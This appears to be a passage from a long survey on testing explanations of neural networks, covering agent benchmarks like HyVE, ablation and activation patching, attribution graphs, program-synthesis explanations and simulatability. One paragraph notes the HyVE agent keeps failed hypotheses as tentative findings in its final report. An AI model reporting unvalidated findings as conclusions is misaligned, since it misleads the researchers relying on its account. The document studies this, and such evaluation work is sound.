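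They then check whether the heads that an agent grouped together are close to one another. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

This is positive if the head is closer to its own group and negative if it is closer to another. These are the average scores for the five tasks on which the researchers report the test:

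| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones on every task, so they contain some information about how the heads behave. They are no better than the published groups on any task, and again they have no consistent advantage over the single pass. On four tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones, but on the Pythia task there was almost no relationship between score and agreement.

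The test covers only attention heads, and it scores only how the heads are grouped, not how the groups are described. An agent could sort the heads perfectly, give every group the wrong role, and still get a perfect score. The test also doesn't rule out memorisation, because groups recalled from a paper score as well as groups found by experiment. It may also produce false negatives, because a head's weights are adapted to the activations it normally receives, so two heads in different layers could do the same job without being interchangeable. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept that leaves several of these problems unsolved.

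### Circuits built from known programs

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided published circuits for most of their tests. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. Khan and colleagues wrote reference descriptions for 163 components by tracing each one back to its line in the program. They left out two recipient-naming circuits because an agent might remember them.

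One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, ½ and ⅓. A neuron layer first marks each token as 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position, giving them equal weight. At the third token, the average of 0, 1 and 0 is ⅓.

The HyVE agent studies one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, HyVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total. It then gives each component one of five tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", along with a short description, and infers the circuit's overall task. If none of its hypotheses passes, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation, so a description in the final report may have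 failed its test.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct component tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every attention head has one of two tags, and every neuron layer has one of the other three. Giving each component the most common tag for its type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen scores barely above this, and the best model scores 15 points above it.

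### Where the validation fails

The three stronger models rarely drew conclusions that their observations didn't support. On a sample of 17 components, Khan and colleagues rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94 out of 2, while Qwen, whose hypotheses often included unsupported details, averaged 1.41.

Their plans for testing those hypotheses were weaker. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 out of 2, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. These ratings are less certain because the two human raters agreed only moderately. GPT-5.4 had trouble carrying out its plans because about half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran but often tested only part of the hypothesis.

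The program that counts "x" shows what a partial test can miss. HyVE proposed that the attention head calculates the running fraction, and planned to replace the head's output with its average to see whether the model's answers got worse. This test can show that the head is needed, but not how it works. In one run, HyVE correctly reported that the head calculates the fraction but wrongly added that it attends more to "x" tokens. The head attends equally to all earlier tokens, and the calculation depends on this. If it gave extra weight to the "x", the average for c, x, a would be more than the correct ⅓.

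Even so, the experiments helped. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, Gemini's score for identifying the task dropped from 0.83 to 0.69 and Claude's from 0.75 to 0.65. Both models' description scores dropped by six or seven points. The changes were much smaller for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Some of the differences may be noise, because Claude's task score had a standard deviation of 0.05 over three runs on a subset of the benchmark.

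### Naming the task and describing the parts

The three stronger models scored much higher on the overall task than on the components. Gemini, for instance, scored 0.83 on the task and 0.59 on the components. One explanation is that the task can be inferred from the data. HyVE receives five examples of inputs and correct outputs for every circuit. If 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18, and other sequences follow the same pattern, a language model may infer, without looking inside the transformer, that the program multiplies each number by the length of the sequence.

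The instructions even encourage this. HyVE is told to infer the task from both the examples and the mechanisms it has found, but to "prioritize the examples" if the two conflict. Khan and colleagues produced the example outputs by running the original program, not the trained transformer, so the outputs are labels in the sense used for the loan classifier. If a transformer had learned something slightly different from its program, an agent that followed this instruction would describe the program.

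Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed stages. The agent tested components by intervention in 15 cases and observed them without intervening in 12. In the other four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Its task accuracy was 77%, the same as HyVE's with the same language model, so an evaluator who looked only at task accuracy would miss that HyVE described the components better.

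But the task and description scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. A task answer is either right or wrong. A component description gets full marks if it is correct and half marks if it is partly correct:

description score = share fully correct + ½ × share partly correct

Gemini's 0.59 could mean that 59% of its descriptions were fully correct and the rest wrong, or that 18% were fully correct and 82% partly correct. At most 59% were fully correct, so on an all-or-nothing standard Gemini did better on tasks. If partly correct descriptions counted as successes, the gap could disappear or reverse. The all-or-nothing comparison isn't quite fair either, because a correct description of a component may need more detail than a correct description of a task.

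The comparison shows that an agent can often name the task without fully describing the parts, but not how often the agent got the task from the examples. The drop in task scores without validation suggests that the examples weren't always enough for Gemini and Claude. Researchers could measure the examples' contribution directly by giving the same language model only the five examples. Its task score would serve as a null control, and any improvement over it would have to come from studying the transformer.

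### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues last tested HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, doing a known task. The model added three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=", and the agent had to explain ten components of the circuit that does the addition. The main analysis of this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the three language models tested as agents, so they are less likely to have memorised it. The researchers used their own interventions to produce reference descriptions, and three people rated HyVE's answers.

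| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, the best at naming tasks in the benchmark, got seven of the ten components wrong. It often treated a component as helping to produce the answer because the component's output pointed to that answer. But a component's output can point to the answer even when the model hardly needs that component. For example, when the researchers translated the last neuron layer's output into words, the correct answer was among the top five for 57% of prompts, yet removing the layer only lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 99%.

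Claude avoided this kind of error with one of the attention heads. The head attended mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed that it was a main route for carrying that number to the end of the prompt. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude dropped that hypothesis and suggested that the head was a backup that would matter only if the stronger routes were missing. In the researchers' own tests, removing two other heads that carry the third number reduced accuracy to 41%, and removing this one as well reduced it to 12%.

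## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

An intervention changes something inside the target model and measures the effect on its output. It can therefore refute an explanation that fits all the recorded activations and outputs, as it did with Claude's first account of the attention head in Llama-3-8B.

Accurate predictions are not enough to show that an explanation describes the model. When two features always coincide in the data, explanations based on either one predict the same outputs. And a description that perfectly predicts a unit's activity shows only what information the unit encodes, not whether the network uses it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction.

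### Three units in a loan classifier

Suppose the bank's classifier has three internal units. P is 1 for a northern postcode and 0 for a southern one. M is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. K is 1 for everybody. The classifier calculates

score = 4P − 3K + 1

and approves the application if the score is positive. Northern applicants score 2 and southern ones −2. Anyone who inspected M could read off the applicant's income, but M has no connection to the score.

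One explanation is that M decides the verdict, and another is that P does. The two explanations predict the same verdict for 90 of the bank's 100 borrowers.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting the unit to 0 (zero ablation), to its average (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resampling). If M determines the verdict, setting M to 0 should make the classifier refuse everyone. In fact it changes nothing, as expected if P determines the verdict. Setting P to 0 gives everyone a score of −2, so the classifier refuses them all, as the postcode explanation predicts.

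Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. In an interchange intervention, the researcher also uses the explanation to work out what the output should become. Take a southern applicant with a low income, whom the classifier refuses, and copy in values from a northern applicant with a high income:

| Change | Income explanation predicts | Postcode explanation predicts | Result |
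|---|---|---|---|
| Copy M | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy P | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Copy K | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Set K to 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

The first two rows refute the income explanation using two applicants for whom both explanations gave the right output.

Huang and colleagues score such tests by interchange accuracy. For each pair of a base input b and a source input s, they copy the unit's value a(s) into the run on b and check the output:

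interchange accuracy = share of pairs where f(b, with a set to a(s)) = predicted output

Across all pairs of the bank's borrowers, P scores 100% under the postcode explanation. M scores 50% under the income explanation, even though a rule based on income matches 90% of the classifier's ordinary outputs.

Causal scrubbing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, tests whether the model's behaviour stays the same when the researcher swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the postcode explanation is right, swapping P's value between any two southern applicants should not change the model's behaviour.

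The last row of the table shows how ablation can mislead readers into thinking that K contains a reason to refuse southern applicants. K is the same for everyone, but the classifier can't refuse anyone without it, so setting K to 0 makes the classifier approve everybody.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same thing in a real model. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal hurt the right answer most. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for that answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. Their activations typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 between questions. The selected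 neurons would therefore have passed a comparison with random neurons, even though they showed no sign of containing information about the particular question.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital, or it may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Both processes would give the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to look for the intermediate step.

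They began with a replacement model, which approximates Claude's neuron layers using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used this model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on this prompt. They then grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to promote "Austin".

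Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups first and then changed the features' activity in Claude itself:

| Change | What the two-step explanation predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, but the answer is still a capital | "Texas" weakened, and Claude named other state capitals |
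| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" does not | As predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | Claude gave other completions |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The answer becomes Sacramento | Sacramento |

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead. Claude then answered "Sacramento" rather than "Austin". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain that answer, so the result shows that Claude can take a state represented at an intermediate step and find its capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and a strong enough "California" signal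 might override that shortcut too.

Some of the other agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' technique holds earlier activations at fixed values, which guarantees that certain effects between features will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

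Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas test as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but point out that the features belong to the replacement model. The test is still partly independent of that model, because Claude produced the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement model misrepresented Claude, it would tend to predict changes that did not occur.

Other researchers have found similar steps without using the same features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups matching those in Claude. Strengthening or reversing five of the six changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the labels, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model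 answer with the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, "state", had no such effect, although its descriptions looked just as sensible. The researchers chose the strength of each change separately, which made the results somewhat more likely to fit the labels.

A language model can also do the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features active in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. But it was also given the question, so a label like "Texas" could have come from the question alone. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups by changing their activity. Suppressing a group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely. This is good evidence that the groups matter to the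 answer. Swapping one state's group for another's would be a better test of the labels, because suppressing or doubling features that generally help the model recall capitals could have the same effects.

Patching can also show where in the network information matters. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that lead from a city to its country and then to the capital. In layers 4 to 12, replacing the entire activation at the city's name with one for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. In layer 24, it had no effect. Replacing the activation at the last word of the prompt had almost no effect up to layer 20 but changed the answer in 100% of prompts in layer 24, so the relevant information had evidently moved there by then. But the patch replaced everything about the city, so it can't show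 by itself that the model represents the country as a separate step.

### GPT-4's descriptions under two tests

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL by both observation and intervention. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test.

In the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each description and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also collected text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the description. The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. The average F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as responding to "days of the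 week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

The descriptions contained some information about when the neurons were active, but far less than one would expect from the original scores. Among these high-scoring descriptions, the F1 score correlated at about −0.1 with the simulation score.

The intervention tested whether the model uses neurons for the concept named in their descriptions. Suppose the concept is years and the prompt is "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on capital cities, verb tenses, unit conversion and number comparison. They swapped the values of different shares of a layer's neurons, choosing the neurons at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions of them matched the concept,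 or by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 chose did about as well as random ones. For numbers they did better than random, but much worse than the neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The test could therefore detect neurons that mattered, which makes the failure of the descriptions more informative. The comparison slightly favoured the activity method, because that method chose neurons using the test prompts.

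If exchanging a neuron doesn't change the model's behaviour, the description may still be right about what activates that neuron. The model may use the neuron in another task, or spread the concept over many neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which exchanging a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

Later tests have mostly amplified or removed a feature instead of swapping its value between two prompts. To compare features more fairly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjust the amplification in their output test so that each feature changes the model's predictions by a similar amount. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) ranks such output-based tests as the most rigorous for descriptions, because they can distinguish what a feature does from what it merely correlates with.

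*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers selected features that were strongly associated with a concept, removed each one, and checked whether predictions about that concept got worse by more than other predictions did. They did for 45% of the selected features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. A strong association was therefore a useful sign of a specific effect, but the test didn't confirm one for most of the selected features. Some of these may lack the proposed function, and the test may have missed it in others.

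### Programs that replace attention heads

Huang and colleagues also question whether English is precise enough for explanations. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and readers can't tell whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest using a programming language instead. Another advantage of a program is that researchers can put it into the model in place of the part it describes.

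Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention heads. They ran four language models on simple children's stories and recorded how much weight each head gave to each earlier token (or, in BERT, to any token). For each head, the explainer, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, received a summary of these weights and wrote a Python program to predict them from the text alone. It then revised the program once, after seeing the stories on which the program did best and worst. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, cost about $150 in total.

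The programs compete on how well their predicted weights Â overlap with the head's real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here i is the token that attends and j is the token it attends to. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the first token and 0.3 to the current one, while the program gives all the weight to the first. The overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. So a program can get the main target right and still have a modest score.

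Hayes and colleagues evaluated the programs on new stories, using the same measure they had used to select the programs. In the main text, they report that the best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. By either set of figures, the programs clearly beat uniform attention and attention to random tokens. Always choosing the first token would be a harder baseline to beat, since many heads in these models attend mostly to that token.

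The overlap measures fidelity for one part of the model. To test whether the match matters, the researchers replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions as the model ran. Each head still determines what information to copy, so the program has to explain only where the head attends. The researchers started with the heads that had the highest overlap.

They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, so a perplexity of 10 would become 11.6. That figure is for the heads that the programs fitted best, tested on the same kind of stories that the explainer had used.

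In the wrong-category control, each replaced head received a random program from a different category, such as one that follows syntax instead of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after only 5% to 10% of the heads had been replaced. The categories overlapped too much to pass the researchers' own check for separation, but the increase was so large that the choice of program plainly mattered.

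A wrong program may be worse than no program, however, because it feeds the model misplaced information. The second control therefore deleted each head's contribution. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion did more damage than the programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the effects of deletion and replacement were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been removed or replaced. Up to that point, the small rise in perplexity is no evidence that the programs had captured the heads' function, because TinyLlama could largely do without those heads.

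The results on question answering are weaker still. Replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy on six tests, and Hayes and colleagues infer that the programs capture the function of these heads almost completely. But deleting the heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them, until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each test had 200 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and small losses would be hard to detect.

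The other awkward finding is that the best program for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama was one the explainer had written for a different head. Choosing each head's program from the whole library raised the average overlap from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama.

These percentages mean that a head's own program ranked first for six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. Picking each winner at random from the model's programs would give an average of one such head per model. So in TinyLlama, seeing a head's attention gave the explainer no visible advantage in writing the winning program for it. Seeing the attention may still have helped the explainer write a better program than average, which one could test by comparing each head's own program with a randomly chosen one.

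A winning program can still describe a head correctly, whatever prompted the explainer to write it, and the overlap score compares the program with that head. But much of the information about individual heads seems to enter when the researchers search the library, rather than when the language model writes the explanation.

### Reading a program from a network's weights

In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each to translate a small neural network into Python (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). The network, whose weights Astra had written, plays a version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play.

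The two explainers received the weights, the network's architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with a computer, but they were told not to run the network or simulate the game, so they couldn't fit a program to the network's recorded moves.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The explainers also agreed that two units register the ball's direction, four calculate its landing column, and the next layer steers the paddle there. This matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network. Neither explainer found any connection to the bricks.

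The rules could account for some of the agreement. Anyone who knows Breakout would expect a good player to follow the ball, so a program written from the rules alone would probably choose many of the same moves. Such a baseline would be useful, but Goworek and colleagues don't report one. The rules also specify what the inputs mean, which makes it easier for the explainers to recognise a unit that tracks the ball.

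Two other experiments show that knowledge of the rules can't be the main explanation. When the researchers told the explainers nothing about the game, both still wrote programs that matched the network's outputs in every board situation. Both worked out that the inputs formed a ten-by-ten grid, and Opus identified the ball and the paddle. The explainers also translated three worse networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, compared with about 503 for Astra's. Their programs again matched every move tested, including the mistakes. An explainer that relied on the rules to work out good moves could hardly match a network that scores 1.

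But the networks were unusually easy to read. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network were nonzero, and its important units acted like on-off switches. It was already a program in the form of a network. Trained networks usually spread their computation over nearly all their weights.

Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra to explain them from the weights, this time without tools. Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when collecting them required the "no-op" action. A simple picture of the first layer's weights would also show the layout. The lack of tools makes this a harder test than Breakout, so the difference in results isn't due only to training.

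Researchers can extract programs from trained transformers without asking a language model to read the weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes one method, which first produces an exactly equivalent program, under a simplifying assumption about one of the transformer's operations. It then removes pieces whose absence barely changes the behaviour. The result is often short and readable. This method tests every simplification by intervention before making it part of the explanation, whereas Goworek and colleagues compared only the finished program's moves with the network's. They could test further predictions of their account of the landing-column units by changing those units.

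### Unnatural internal states

Changing one part of a network can produce a combination of activations that no ordinary input would. Suppose all the natural activations for some class lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre.

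In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example and show that several common interventions also produce unnatural states in real models. They mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15. An unnatural state is harmless to many claims if what is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers, but it is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't normally use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

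Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

The danger was greatest when a program searched for an intervention that worked. In tests on the choice between "he" and "she", the search ran on models with pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, and between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions it found depended mainly on those pathways. Measuring the distance between the altered state and its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify the false successes, which tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

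Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later neurons to the values they take on ordinary inputs and checking whether the effect remained. This usually revealed the false successes, but it was unreliable when each neuron's value was normal and only the combination was unusual.

Unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models showed little sign of hidden pathways, with at most 0.8% of successful interventions depending on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one experiment on grammar, but that experiment deliberately kept the search away from the directions the model was known to use. Hidden pathways may therefore be uncommon in ordinary use, although the check would miss many that involve only unusual combinations of normal neuron values.

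### Redundant parts and equal effects

Redundancy can hide a part's contribution. If the loan classifier had two postcode units and approved an application when either was active, removing one would change nothing. An auditor who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because models often have several pathways for the same behaviour.

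Yavuz measured how often one group of neurons could replace another. The experiment used questions with an intermediate answer, such as a riddle that leads from The Lion King to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to the values they had when the model answered the first step alone. Changing all 12 usually switched the model's answer from the final one to the intermediate one, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

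Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the answer to the Lion King riddle took as few as four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This was true for three of the ten questions where the full group changed the preference in Qwen, seven of ten in Llama and seven of eight in Gemma. A successful experiment on one subset therefore doesn't rule out other routes to the same answer.

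The result also does not show that the neurons contain only the intermediate answer. Copying in values from a different question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

Different mechanisms can also respond to an intervention in the same way. One of the bank's possible classifiers checks a list of northern postcodes, and another estimates house prices and applies a cut-off. Each has an internal value that differs between northern and southern applicants. Copying that value from a northern applicant to a southern one changes the verdict in both classifiers, so the auditor can't use this test to distinguish them. The auditor would have to intervene on the earlier steps, where one classifier looks up a postcode and the other calculates a price.

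In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues showed that even thorough testing can fail to single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test each one. Several incompatible algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy on the same network, and a single algorithm could fit several different parts of it equally well. Large models have more possible explanations than anyone can test.

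*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind such claims. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the chosen parts cover every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a controlled intervention supports a claim about what the change did, but explaining how the unmodified model works takes further evidence.

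## Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs

A good explanation of a model should help someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. Suppose an auditor knows that the loan classifier approved a northern applicant with a high income, and wants to predict its decision on a northern applicant with a low income. The explanation "it approved because of the postcode" would lead the auditor to predict approval, which is correct, whereas "it approved because of the income" would lead them to predict rejection. The auditor can run this test without examining the classifier's internals.

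Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the target model's outputs. The observer may be a person or another language model, and makes each prediction with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means how often the observer's predictions match the target model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Evaluators credit the gain in accuracy to the explanation, but an explanation can raise accuracy without describing how the model works, either by revealing the answer or by teaching the observer about the task.

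### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer predicts the model's answer to the question that the explanation is about. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this explanation can pick the answer without knowing anything about the model.

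Explanations very often give away the answer, which is called leakage. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason usually points to a conclusion, but it makes the observer's accuracy hard to interpret.

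Their correction first checks whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. It then calculates the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and averages the two:

adjusted gain = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on the others)

Adjusting for leakage can change which explanations look best. On the common-sense questions, the observer's accuracy was 92.3% with one system's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the gain was −1.3 points for the system's explanations and 14.7 points for the human ones. The adjusted figures are less stable, though, because the smaller group gets half the weight. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score.

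People's ratings of the explanations depended more on whether an explanation leaked the answer than on whether it helped the observer.

A simpler solution is to explain the model's answer to one question and have the observer predict its answer to another. The explanation then can't simply state the answer the observer has to predict.

### Explanations that teach the task

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers to new questions just by teaching the task. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) imagine an explainer that writes about calculus. If the target model usually gets calculus questions right, these texts will help an observer predict its answers, even though they contain no information about the model.

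The same thing can happen with the loan classifier, which is right about 90 of the bank's 100 borrowers. Suppose an observer can tell who will repay 70% of the time, and expects the classifier to make the same judgement. One explanation teaches the observer that people with high incomes repay. Another says that the classifier goes by postcode, but the observer puts one postcode in ten in the wrong half of the city. The table shows how many of the classifier's decisions the observer predicts:

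| What the observer has | Classifier right (90 borrowers) | Classifier wrong (10 borrowers) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| A lesson about the task | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A description of the classifier | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Both explanations have a gain of 24 points, but an observer given the lesson can't predict any of the classifier's mistakes. An evaluator would see this difference only by scoring the two groups separately, just as fidelity is more informative when measured on the disagreement set.

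Mills and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using questions without an objectively correct answer. They wrote scenarios on 12 topics on which models behave differently from one another, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each scenario had five blanks to fill with different phrases. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, so that an observer couldn't do well just by copying the answers to similar examples.

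GPT-4, serving as the observer, saw ten of the target model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicted how likely the model was to answer "yes" to a new question. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved its predictions. GPT-4 did seem able to use explanations, since its prediction error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when the researchers gave it a rough but true description of an artificial model, and to 0.16 when they gave it that model's exact weights. However, the artificial model was simpler than a language model, and the two language models in the study were small even for 2023.

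*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses questions that have correct answers, but keeps only those that the observer and the target model answer differently. An observer that relies on its own knowledge of the task will then predict the target's answer wrongly, so it needs the target's reasoning.

Training models to write reasoning that helps an observer in this way raised the observer's accuracy on such questions by only about two points. The training worked much better for prompts that contained a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. On those prompts, a combined measure of how well the observer could tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer rose by 35 points. Models can probably learn to report that a hint influenced them more easily than they can learn to describe their reasoning in general,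 and even this skill did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer.

### Self-explanations from 18 models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models' explanations of their own answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one of the seven tasks, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. The researchers then picked a second patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers and predicted what the model being tested would say about the second patient.

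A gain of ten points means more if the observer was already 85% accurate than if it was 60% accurate. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

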